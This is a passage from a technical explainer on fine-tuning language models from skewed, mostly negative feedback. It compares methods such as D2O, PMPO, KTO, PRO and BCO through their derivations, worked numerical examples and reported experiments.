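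The method also samples new answers as the model improves, but this hardly changed harmfulness, which was −4.27 with the new samples and −4.21 without them. Sampling during training is slow, so Duan and colleagues generated most of the answers beforehand.

Results on two other models suggest that rejected answers help most when a model still has a lot of harmful behavior to remove. Training Qwen2-1.5B to imitate the instructed samples lowered its harmfulness from 5.61 to −0.71, while D2O lowered it to −3.81. Phi-3-mini had already been through safety training and started at −14.93. D2O lowered its score to −15.13, but imitating the samples lowered it slightly more, to −15.50, and also produced more helpful answers.

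Duan and colleagues then gave Phi-3-mini better positive examples, which the model had corrected itself and GPT-4o had screened. Harmfulness changed little, from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. The better examples thus mainly improved helpfulness, about which the rejected answers provided little information.

### Where PMPO's KL term comes from

In D2O, the anchor is a design choice. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive theirs from the aim of making good outputs more likely. PMPO is a preference-based version of an older reinforcement learning method called MPO, and the derivation uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps:

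1. Take the reference model's outputs and reweight each by its chance of being good. This gives a target distribution, *q*.
2. Train the policy to imitate *q*, by maximizing the average of log π(*y*|*x*) over outputs drawn from *q*.

If the only labels are rejections, nobody has said which outputs are good. But the chance that an output is good is one minus the chance that it is bad. Let *b*(*y*) be the chance that output *y* is bad, and *f* the share of the reference model's outputs for this prompt that are bad. The target is then

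$$q(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\big(1-b(y)\big)}{1-f}$$

Substituting this into the second step splits the objective in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log\pi]=\frac{1}{1-f}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[b\,\log\pi]\Big)$$

The first average is over everything the reference model produces. It equals the negative of the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, plus a constant that training can't change. The second average is *f* times the average of log π over bad outputs alone. Multiplying everything by (1 − *f*)/*f* leaves the best policy for the prompt unchanged and gives

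$$\mathcal{J}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathrm{bad}}[\log\pi(y|x)]\;-\;\frac{1}{f}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The first term is gradient ascent on the rejected outputs. The objective also has a KL term, so gradient ascent without that anchor optimizes only half of it.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and only C is bad. Then *f* = 0.2, so the KL term should have a weight of 5. The best policy divides C's probability between A and B in proportion to their original probabilities, which gives A 0.625, B 0.375 and C 0.

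### Setting the weight

The weight 1/*f* falls as the true share of bad outputs rises. It is only 1.1 when 90% of outputs are bad and the policy therefore has to move far from the reference model. It rises to 100 when 1% are bad and almost everything is worth keeping.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/*f* with a single constant, β, for all prompts. In the example with A, B and C, a β of 10 pulls too strongly toward the reference model and leaves C with a probability of 0.11. With a β of 2, the push against C exceeds this pull however improbable C becomes, so the objective has no maximum.

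The right weight depends on the share of answers that are bad, which can't be read from skewed feedback. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, 20% were bad, so the right weight is 5. A developer who took the share from the labels, 93% of which were negative, would set the weight to about 1.08. The same 108 labels could have come from an assistant with 80% bad answers, for which the right weight is 1.25. If users flag bad answers at random, the flagged answers are a representative sample for the first term, but the developer still needs an outside estimate of *f* for the second.

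*NFT* (2025), a method for training models on mathematics problems, estimates the model's success rate on each question and uses that rate to express the distribution of wrong answers in terms of the distribution of right ones. Training on the wrong answers then also trains the model of the right ones. This is practical when a program checks every attempt, but a log of voluntary complaints doesn't supply the success rate.

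When good outputs are available too, PMPO adds ordinary training on them:

$$\mathcal{J}=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{good}}[\log\pi]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{bad}}[\log\pi]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The two groups have separate averages, so α sets each group's total influence regardless of how many examples it contains. With α = 0.5, eight likes would count as much as a hundred flags.

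### What the sweeps found

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the theory on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure stand, walk and run. At each moment the policy proposed four actions, and a learned function ranked them by predicted future reward. The best two counted as accepted and the other two as rejected. The researchers trained the policy with KL weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

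Training on accepted actions worked about equally well at every weight. With rejected actions alone, performance depended heavily on the weight, which had to be above 1, and without a KL term the policy soon collapsed. Training on both worked over a wider range of weights, but the best results needed a weight above 0.5.

The language experiment gave similar results. The researchers took Gemma 2B, a small pretrained model, and 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. For each prompt the model wrote four answers, a reward model ranked them, and the top two counted as accepted. The reward rose whether the model trained on accepted answers, rejected answers or both, and it rose fastest with both. Training with rejected answers was stable only if β was high enough, above 1 − α, which is 1 when there are no accepted answers.

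The threshold is probably 1 because the formula gives the push away from bad outputs a total weight of 1 and the pull toward the reference model's outputs a total weight of β. When β is below 1, the push is stronger than the pull, and the squeezing effect dominates. Half of the samples counted as bad in these experiments, so the derivation gives β = 2, which is also the researchers' default for training on rejections alone.

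Training with both kinds of answer was also the quickest to exploit the reward model. Midway through, the reward stayed high while GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original less often. An anchor doesn't prevent this because it can't correct errors in the labels.

These labels differ from a log of complaints in ways that make the task easier. "Rejected" meant the worse two of four answers, so a good answer could be rejected and a bad one accepted, depending on the others. There was also one rejection for every acceptance, even when training used only the rejections. The ranking came from a reward model trained on human preference pairs, so it carried information about good answers. The experiment therefore shows that rejections can steer a language model when every prompt has fresh samples and a complete ranking, but not that sparse user flags can do the same.

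Except in the robot experiment described below, the researchers regularly replaced the anchor, the reference model, with a newer version of the policy so that the policy could keep improving. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes such repeated updates for DPO and a related method, and finds that a careless choice of samples and reference models can make the policy oscillate or lose its variety. The analysis doesn't cover PMPO, but a developer who resets the anchor after every batch of complaints faces a similar choice.

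### Stacking blocks with mostly bad data

Abdolmaleki and colleagues' robot experiment is closer to a product log, because the researchers could use only existing data, with no new attempts. A simulated robot arm had to stack colored shapes using camera images. The data were 140,000 episodes recorded during an earlier training run, many of them poor. The researchers trained a function on all the episodes to predict future reward, then used it to label each action in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected.

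| Training data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all 140,000 episodes | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Accepted actions and imitation | 26 |
| Rejected actions and imitation | 77 |
| Accepted actions, rejected actions and imitation | 93 |

Imitation alone copied the robot's mistakes along with its successes, and the labelled episodes contained too few accepted actions to learn from. Combining imitation with learning from the rejected actions more than tripled the reward. Adding the accepted actions as well raised the reward by another 16 points, although they had been almost useless without the rejected ones.

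Imitating a large sample of the reference model's outputs has the same effect as the KL term because, as in the derivation, the KL divergence from the reference model depends on the policy only through the average of log π over those outputs. Here the "reference model" was the mixture of policies that produced the 140,000 episodes.

That anchor was unusually rich. It covered all 140,000 episodes, though only the first 40,000 had labels. The earlier run had continued until the robot stopped improving, so if the episodes were in order, the 100,000 unlabelled ones came from later and probably better versions of the policy. Training on rejections could remove the bad behavior because the unlabelled episodes contained plenty of good behavior. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the dataset to make the effect strong and that it may be weaker in more natural settings. The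 labels were also denser than user feedback, since every action in the first 40,000 episodes had one.

### Exact and sampled anchors

Abdolmaleki and colleagues list as a limitation that PMPO needs a good estimate of the KL term. For language models, they estimate it efficiently by comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position in a sampled answer. The robot data came without such probabilities, so they had to rely on a large number of unlabelled examples.

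D2O's samples are a rougher version of the same anchor. If they come from the reference model without any instructions, the average log-ratio in the D2O loss estimates the negative KL divergence, using 11 answers per prompt. This helps explain why one version of D2O failed, since it was anchored to Alpaca with all its harmful behavior. The moral instructions moved the anchor to a better-behaved Alpaca. PMPO's KL term has no such correction, so PMPO can remove only the faults that appear in the rejected outputs.

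The direction of the KL term also matters. PMPO's version averages over the reference model's outputs, so it mainly penalizes the policy for giving them too little probability. Suppose a policy samples from the reference model's distribution half the time and otherwise produces nonsense that the reference model never would. PMPO's penalty is only log 2, about 0.69, while the standard penalty, which averages over the policy's own outputs, is infinite.

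Google DeepMind's later paper *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) used PMPO to train Dreamer 4, an agent that learns to play Minecraft from recorded games by practicing in a learned simulation. To keep the agent's behavior reasonable, the training penalized departures from a frozen copy of the policy learned by imitation, using the standard direction of the KL divergence instead of PMPO's original one. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds without ever practicing in the real game, though it did so in only 0.7% of episodes. It learned from both good and bad actions, so its success does not show that PMPO's reject-only form works.

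### Can rejection be enough?

Other studies that separate the two signals also favor using both. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) trained an agent to navigate around obstacles. The agent improved slowly with negative feedback alone. It got stuck with positive feedback alone because the method reinterpreted every failed attempt as a success at reaching some other goal. The combination did best, with positive examples dominating early and negative feedback mattering more as the agent improved.

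*FlowCPO* (2026) trained an image generator on preferred images while pushing it away from dispreferred ones, and varied the strength of the push. A weak push gave about the same results as training on preferred images alone. A push ten times as strong worsened most scores, and one a hundred times as strong made training collapse. The best compromise was a moderate pull *toward* the dispreferred images, which suggests that they were more useful as an anchor than as something to avoid.

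In the position paper *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) takes the opposite view and cites D2O in support. Cheng argues that what people like depends on context and can't be fully specified, whereas errors are separate and checkable. In Cheng's account, each new prohibition shrinks the set of allowed answers, and after enough of them almost any remaining answer is acceptable.

D2O is weak evidence for this, because the method nearly failed when its samples lacked instructions describing good behavior. And where good answers are rare, even an anchored model shifts most of the probability taken from rejected answers to bad answers that nobody has rejected yet. Cheng expects prohibitions to work best for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples. The user who wanted a text message instead of a 200-word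 letter was complaining about a quality in this second group.

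## KTO and PRO: ten or a hundred bad examples per good one

A log full of complaints usually contains a few compliments too, and a developer needs to know how few good examples are enough. KTO still beat DPO with ten bad examples for every good one. At a hundred to one, both KTO and a newer method, PRO, produced gibberish, but PRO stopped doing so when researchers strengthened its anchor.

### The KTO loss

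Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this account, people compare an outcome with a reference point, care less about each further gain or loss, and typically weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

KTO starts from the log-ratio

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

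which is positive if training has made the answer more probable. DPO compares this quantity between two answers to the same prompt. KTO has only one answer, so it compares the log-ratio with a reference point, *z*₀, which is the average of *r* over the policy's own answers. That average is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. The value of an answer is then

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r-z_0)\big)&\text{if the answer is good}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-r)\big)&\text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

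and the loss is the average of λ − *v*, where λ is λ_D for good ("desirable") answers and λ_U for bad ("undesirable") ones. Training raises good answers above the reference point and pushes bad ones below it. Because σ flattens at both ends, an answer far from the reference point has little further effect. A higher β makes the curve flatten sooner.

Calculating *z*₀ exactly would mean sampling new answers throughout training, which is slow. KTO estimates it from the answers already in the batch:

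1. Pair each prompt with the answer to the next prompt.
2. Average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs.
3. If the average is negative, use zero, since a KL divergence can't be negative.

Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correctly matched pairs because people often chose those answers for being especially good or bad, which gives them unusually large log-ratios. Training also treats *z*₀ as a fixed number, so the reference point changes only the strength of each update. With *z* = *r* − *z*₀, that strength is

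$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)$$

The update raises log π(*y*|*x*) for a good answer and lowers it for a bad one.

To see which parts matter, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on balanced data, removing one part at a time. Fixing *z*₀ at zero lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 53.5 to 49.5, and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 49.0. Replacing σ with a straight line, so that updates never fade, reduced the BBH score to 6.1. The fading therefore matters much more than the reference point, as the collapse under gradient ascent suggests.

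### When nearly every example is bad

If nearly every answer in a batch is bad, the answers used to estimate *z*₀ are bad too, and training is making them less probable. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a model may learn to avoid a bad answer regardless of the prompt, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of −6, −2, 1 and −5. Their average is negative (−3), so KTO sets *z*₀ to zero. With a log of complaints, this would probably happen in most batches, even after the policy had moved far from the reference model.

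When *z*₀ is zero, the loss on a bad answer is λ_U σ(β*r*), which behaves much like NPO's loss. With β = 0.1, the push falls to 79% of its initial strength once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, and to 2.7% after a fall of 50, compared with 54% and 1.3% for NPO. KTO trained on bad answers alone therefore has the same limits as NPO.

An accurate *z*₀ would make the push fade sooner. Suppose the log-ratio of a bad answer has fallen to −30 while the average for the policy's own answers has risen to 20. The bad answer is then 50 below the reference point, and the push on it should have fallen to 2.7% of its initial strength. If the estimate of *z*₀ is stuck at zero, the push is still at 18%, about seven times too strong.

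The fading can also weaken the rare good examples. When training on thousands of bad answers lowers the probability of a good answer that shares their style, its log-ratio becomes strongly negative and the push to raise it again fades. At a log-ratio of −50, that push would have only 2.7% of its initial strength.

Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a label that strongly conflicts with what the model has learned may be wrong, and KTO largely ignores it. That could help with feedback like BlenderBot 3's, where crowdworkers judged about half of the disliked messages to be good. However, every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so KTO can ignore a wrong label only after the model has learned enough from other labels to contradict it.

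### Weighting the rare good examples

To offset the skew, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend reweighting the examples so that

$$1\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\;\le\;\frac{3}{2}$$

where *n_D* and *n_U* are the numbers of good and bad examples. With 100 good examples, 10,000 bad ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 100 and 150. At the start of training every example is at the reference point, so only the weights differ. With λ_D = 100, the good examples have a combined influence of 100 × 100 = 10,000, the same as the bad ones.

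The researchers found this range by experiment, and the best value within it depends on the data. On lopsided samples from three preference datasets, a ratio of 4:3 in favor of good examples worked best, whichever label was rarer. On a fourth dataset, UltraFeedback, 1:1 was best. They also varied λ_D on balanced UltraFeedback data, with λ_U fixed at 1:

| λ_D | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
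| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Halving the weight of good examples lowered the BBH score by 22 points, while doubling it lowered BBH by 7 points and GSM8K by more than 10. Even a weight of 1.33, which is within the recommended range, lowered BBH by 7 points. Developers should therefore treat the rule as a starting point.

The rule favors good examples, although in prospect theory losses weigh more than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this is because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. They say that giving bad examples the greater total weight may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output, but they don't report a test of this. This exception may be more relevant than the rule to a developer who receives mostly safety complaints.

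### What the weights can't supply

Reweighting leaves the developer with the same 100 good answers. With β = 0.1 and λ_D = 100, the gradient weight on a good answer stays above the initial weight on a single bad one until the good answer's log-probability ratio to the reference model is about 60 above the reference point, *z*₀. For a 100-token answer and a *z*₀ near zero, each token's probability would have to rise by about 82% on average. The model could do this by memorizing the 100 answers instead of learning what they have in common.

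The reference point gives little protection against this. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, if the model crudely makes good examples more probable, *z*₀ rises too and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what makes an answer good. But a model that memorizes one answer to one prompt raises that answer's log-ratio with little effect on the mismatched pairs, so *z*₀ barely changes.

Large weights also magnify mistakes. Crowdworkers disagreed with about a tenth of the likes on BlenderBot 3's messages. If 10 of the 100 good examples were wrong, they would have as much influence as 1,000 complaints. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when users disagree about which of two answers to a prompt is better, a KTO update favors the majority's choice, but the proof assumes equal weights. With λ_D = 100, one like would outweigh 99 dislikes of the same answer.

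The rule also uses only the number of labels, not how readily users give them. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, users liked 8 and flagged 100, so the rule sets λ_D between 12.5 and 18.75. If 80% of the answers were good, each like stood for 1,000 good answers and each flag for 20 bad ones. To restore the true mix, a like would need 50 times the weight of a flag. If 80% were bad, it would need only about 3 times the weight. The rule gives the same weights in both cases because it balances the two labels rather than correcting for who reports.

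Even when good and bad examples are balanced over the whole dataset, individual training steps can be unbalanced. All the experiments in the KTO paper used 32 examples per step. If batches are random and there is one good example per ten bad ones, about 5% of batches contain no good example. At one per hundred, the figure is 73%. Most steps then only make answers less likely, and long runs of such steps are interrupted by large corrections, because a single good example's weight of 100 exceeds the combined weight of the 31 bad ones in its batch. Larger batches, or a rule that every batch must contain a good example, would make training smoother.

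### Ten bad examples per good one

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the method on Llama-7B. They began with preference pairs, labelled each preferred answer good and each rejected answer bad, and then randomly discarded more and more of the good ones. With 90% discarded, there were ten bad examples for every good one, and most bad answers no longer had a preferred counterpart. They set λ_U to 1 and λ_D to 13.33, which gives the 4:3 ratio. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs.

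DPO was a weak baseline at this scale. In the same paper, DPO and the other methods tested before KTO gave virtually no improvement over ordinary training on good answers for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Llama models given DPO without that ordinary training tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. KTO's better results than DPO therefore don't show that the lopsided data produced a very good model. If Llama-7B was first trained on preferred answers, as some models in the paper were, it had also seen more good examples than the ratio suggests.

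A second experiment gives clearer evidence that KTO doesn't need pairs. The researchers kept only one answer per prompt from the OpenAssistant conversations, which removed 72% of the data, and trained Mistral-7B on the rest with KTO. The model beat the dataset's answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are about 3.6 points, so KTO lost little without pairs, but its lead over DPO is uncertain. The data were not selected to be mostly bad examples.

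Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried KTO with good examples only and got results similar to ordinary training on the same answers. They don't report a run with bad examples only.

### How PRO takes DPO apart

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) derives its method, PRO, by splitting the DPO loss into a part that trains the model on labels and a part that acts as an anchor.

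Take two answers to one prompt. Let *d* be the difference between their log-ratios multiplied by β, and let *p* be the chance that a rater prefers the first. The DPO loss for this pair is −*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*). Because log σ(*d*) − log σ(−*d*) = *d*, it can be rewritten as

$$-\Big(p-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(B\big(\tfrac12\big)\,\Big\|\,B\big(\sigma(d)\big)\Big)\;+\;\log 2$$

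where *B*(*q*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *q*.

The first term, the optimizer, raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. Guo and colleagues show that it can be written as each answer's log-probability multiplied by a score for that answer. This form no longer needs pairs, since a thumbs-up can supply a positive score and a thumbs-down a negative one. For an answer with a negative score, the optimizer is gradient ascent.

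The second term, the regularizer, is smallest when *d* is zero, so it pulls the two log-ratios together. If it covered every possible answer, it would pull the policy toward the reference model, because probabilities sum to one, so the log-ratios can all be equal only if they are all zero. But DPO applies it only to the labelled pair. If both answers become a thousand times less probable, *d* and the loss stay the same. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination, since the loss determines the gap between the two log-ratios but not how probable either answer should be. This allows the likelihood displacement described earlier.

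### One stand-in for every unseen answer

The remedy is to apply the regularizer to all possible answers, but there are far too many to list. Sampling some of them would leave the others unconstrained. Guo and colleagues instead treat all the unlabelled answers as a single "hyper response", *H*. Its probability is easy to calculate because it is whatever the labelled answers leave over:

$$\pi(H|x)=1-\sum_{\text{labelled }y}\pi(y|x)$$

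The PRO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi(y|x)\big]+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(B\big(\tfrac12\big)\,\Big\|\,B\big(\sigma(d_{12})\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here *s*(*y*) is an answer's score and *d*₁₂ is the value of *d* for two items drawn from the labelled answers and *H*. The new constant α sets the strength of the anchor.

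In the earlier example, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a user flags C. A and B then form *H*, with a probability of 0.8. Suppose β is 1, C's score is −½, and the regularizer draws C and *H* equally often. These are the results for different values of α:

| α | Best probability for C |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.03 |
| 4 or less | No optimum; training keeps pushing C toward zero |

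The threshold of 4 comes from comparing the two terms when C is already very improbable. Each further drop of 1 in C's log-probability lowers the first term by β/2 and raises the second by about αβ/8. The second therefore rises faster than the first falls only if α is above 4. Guo and colleagues prove that an optimum always exists when α is above some threshold, which depends on the scores and on how the regularizer draws answers. Both changes are proportional to β, so a higher β doesn't help if α is too low.

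Because PRO groups answers, its loss in the example is the same whether *H*'s probability goes mostly to A or mostly to B. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the total for *H* is fixed and nearly all unseen answers start with tiny probabilities. That argument is weaker for long answers, because a flagged 200-word letter may have had almost no probability before training. *H* then has nearly all the probability both before and after, and fixing its total does little to determine whether the model will write a text message or gibberish. PRO does set a point at which training stops lowering each flagged answer's probability, but what the model writes instead still depends on what the reference model tends to write and on any good examples.

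### A hundred bad examples per good one

Guo and colleagues tested both methods on Pythia-6.9B, an older base model, using about 170,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They split the pairs into good and bad answers, then discarded 99% of one kind, which left roughly 1,700 answers of that kind and 170,000 of the other. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

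For the first runs, they used the β that had worked best for each method on the full data. With 1% of the good answers, KTO won 22.56% of comparisons and PRO only 5.57%. Both models produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Guo and colleagues suspected that the models had moved too far from the reference model for so little data. Raising β tenfold and a hundredfold did not solve the problem. They then raised α for PRO, with these results:

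| Data kept | KTO | PRO, α = 2.5 | PRO, α = 10 | PRO, α = 17.5 | PRO, α = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of good answers, all bad ones | 22.56% | 5.57% | 35.24% | 57.21% | 52.02% |
| 1% of bad answers, all good ones | 48.33% | 48.87% | 50.64% | 47.83% | 47.94% |

The recovery from 5.57% to 57.21% came entirely from a stronger anchor, with no new data. The calculation above suggests why β had not helped. If α was below the threshold for this dataset, training would have had no stopping point at any value of β.

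The best result exceeds the 53.37% that PRO achieved with the full dataset. However, the researchers tuned α on the reduced data, while the full-data result was apparently their best over values of β alone. A stronger anchor might have improved the full-data model too, so the comparison doesn't show that discarding good answers improves a model.

PRO's need for tuning makes it harder to use in practice. A developer who chose 10 instead of 17.5 would have lost 22 points, and finding the right value required thousands of good answers to compare with or some other reliable test. Someone with only 100 good examples would have to keep some of them out of training to tune with.

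### Why the two results need not conflict

KTO beat DPO in one paper with ten bad examples per good one, but produced gibberish in the other with a hundred. The tenfold difference in ratio may be enough to explain the different results. The ten-to-one experiment also kept far more good answers, about 17,000 from Anthropic's dataset alone if the researchers used all of it, compared with 1,700 in the hundred-to-one experiment. If the concern is that a model will memorize the good examples, their number matters more than the ratio.

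The two papers also used different models. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO without prior training on good answers beat DPO on Llama models, but found no significant difference on Pythia models. They suggest that the advantage appears only in sufficiently capable models. The papers measured success differently too. One reports that KTO stayed ahead of DPO, and the other reports a win rate against the dataset's preferred answers. A model could beat DPO and still do poorly against those answers.

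The most important difference may be the weights. The KTO researchers set λ_D to 13.33 for their lopsided data. By the same rule, the experiment with 1% of the good answers needed a λ_D of 100 to 150. Guo and colleagues report KTO's β and the changes they made to it for that experiment, but not its λ values. If they left both weights at the default of 1, the good answers had about 1% of the total influence at the start, and KTO was close to negative-only training. The 22.56% would then measure KTO without the correction its designers recommend. If they used the recommended weights, the result is stronger evidence that reweighting fails at this ratio.

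The comparison also favors PRO because the researchers tuned its anchor but don't report a similar search over KTO's weights. KTO was well ahead at the initial settings. The experiment still shows that a method can fail badly on data with a hundred bad examples per good one and recover when its anchor is strong enough.

### When good examples are plentiful

With 1% of the bad answers and all of the good ones, both methods won about 48% of comparisons without tuning. Guo and colleagues conclude that unlearning bad answers is harder than learning good ones. PRO's results also varied by less than 3 points as α changed.

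This is partly because training can lower a bad answer's log-probability without limit but can't raise a good answer's above zero. Errors in the strength of the push are therefore more dangerous when most examples are bad. The weighting rule can create a smaller version of the same danger when most examples are good. With 10,000 good answers and 100 bad ones, it sets λ_U to about 67 to 100 if λ_D is 1, so each bad answer receives a very strong downward push.

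Once the anchor was strong enough, however, bad examples were at least as useful as good ones. The model trained on nearly all the bad answers and few good ones won 57.21% of comparisons, while the best model with the opposite mix won 50.64%. This result comes from one older model, one dataset and one automatic judge, but it suggests that rejected answers contain information that methods with weak anchors fail to use. PMPO's robot experiment suggested the same.

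### Training on rejected answers only

Some developers have no good examples. *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for KTO in Hugging Face's TRL training library, says a dataset should in theory contain at least one good and one bad answer. It also says, without giving details, that some users have succeeded with only one kind, and it recommends a conservative learning rate for rejected-only data.

A lower learning rate makes each step smaller, which gives the developer more time to notice a problem and stop, but it doesn't change the direction of the steps, so training for long enough could still end in collapse. The weighting rule can't help either, because λ_D has no effect when there are no good examples to weight. For datasets with both labels, the documentation recommends raising the weight of the rarer label until the weighted ratio is between 1:1 and 4:3, a narrower range than in the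 original paper.

The advice on learning rates has also become more cautious. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and warn that too high a rate makes good answers less probable along with bad ones. Hugging Face advises a rate between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, and usually no higher than 10⁻⁶ when β is 0.1. For small datasets, it recommends more passes through the data instead of a higher rate. It also recommends at least four examples per device at each step, since the estimate of *z*₀ is poor with fewer, even if the total batch is large.

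The library offers an alternative loss, called APO-zero, that doesn't estimate *z*₀ and so avoids using a reference point calculated from bad answers. But the documentation recommends it when the good answers in the dataset are better than the model's usual output, so it isn't designed for a log with no good answers.

Rejected-only data also make a failing run harder to detect. The library records the average log-ratios of good and bad answers during training, and Ethayarajh and colleagues describe a fall in both as the warning sign. Without good answers, the developer sees only the log-ratio of the bad ones, which falls whether the model is improving or collapsing. The recorded KL estimate may not help, because it comes from mismatched bad answers and could stay near zero while the model drifts. The developer would have to read new samples from the model or measure its drift on ordinary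 answers from outside the complaint data.

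## Binary Classifier Optimization and the problem of who flags what

KTO's weights and PRO's anchor address the number of complaints, but not what they are about or who makes them. Suppose an assistant writes well and codes badly. Most of its likes will come from writing prompts and most of its dislikes from coding prompts. A model can then fit the labels by learning that code is bad, without learning what was wrong with the code. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method (BCO) for learning from likes and dislikes, and its first version included a correction for this problem.

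### A classifier that approximates DPO

BCO trains the policy as if it were a classifier. The score for an answer is the reward that the policy implies, *r* = β log(π/π_ref), and training tries to put liked answers above a cutoff δ and disliked answers below it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{liked}}\big[\log\sigma(r-\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{disliked}}\big[\log\sigma(\delta-r)\big]$$

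The loss needs no pairs, but it has a close link to DPO. Take a liked and a disliked answer to the same prompt, and let *a* and *b* be their rewards minus δ. The BCO loss for the two is the logarithm of

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})=\big(1+e^{b-a}\big)+e^{-a}+e^{b}$$

and the DPO loss is the logarithm of the first bracket on the right. The BCO loss is therefore always the larger of the two, so lowering it also lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss. The gap depends on the last two terms, whose sum is smallest when δ lies midway between the two rewards.

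Suppose training has made both answers less probable, and the liked one now has a reward of −1 and the disliked one −3. The DPO loss is only 0.13, because the gap between the rewards is already wide. With δ = 0, the BCO loss is 1.36, mostly because the liked answer is still below the cutoff. With δ = −2, it falls to 0.63. Jung and colleagues therefore set δ, which they call the reward shift, midway between the average reward of liked answers and that of disliked ones, and update it throughout training.

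KTO's reference point can't follow the rewards down in this way because it can't be negative. When Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on preference pairs, the reference point fell to zero early and stayed there. The problem predicted in the previous section for logs full of complaints therefore also occurs when good and bad examples are equally common.

BCO also keeps learning from good answers that have become very improbable. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0, as a good answer's log-ratio falls from 0 to −50, the weight on its gradient almost vanishes under KTO but roughly doubles under BCO. This preserves the influence of rare good examples, but also that of mistaken likes.

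Computing the reward shift, δ, requires liked answers. If a developer with flag-only feedback fixes δ at zero, the loss is the same as NPO's up to a constant factor. Setting δ to the average reward of the flagged answers would be worse. As those rewards fell, δ would fall too, so on average they would never get far below it and the gradient lowering them would hardly shrink. BCO would then behave much like gradient ascent.

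### Separating the topic from the fault

To stop the model from confusing the topic with the fault, the first version of BCO multiplies the loss on each disliked answer by *p*⁺(*x*)/*p*⁻(*x*). Here *p*⁺(*x*) is the probability of the prompt among liked answers and *p*⁻(*x*) its probability among disliked ones. Few prompts occur often enough to count, but a classifier that predicts the label from the prompt alone can estimate the ratio. By Bayes' rule,

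$$\frac{p^{+}(x)}{p^{-}(x)}=\frac{P(\mathrm{like}\,|\,x)}{P(\mathrm{dislike}\,|\,x)}\times\frac{n^{-}}{n^{+}}$$

where *n*⁺ and *n*⁻ are the numbers of likes and dislikes. The last factor is 1 when the labels are balanced, but not when feedback is skewed. Here is an example with 100 likes and 1,000 dislikes:

| | Writing | Coding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Dislikes | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
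| Weight of each dislike | 4 | 0.25 | |
| Weighted dislikes | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

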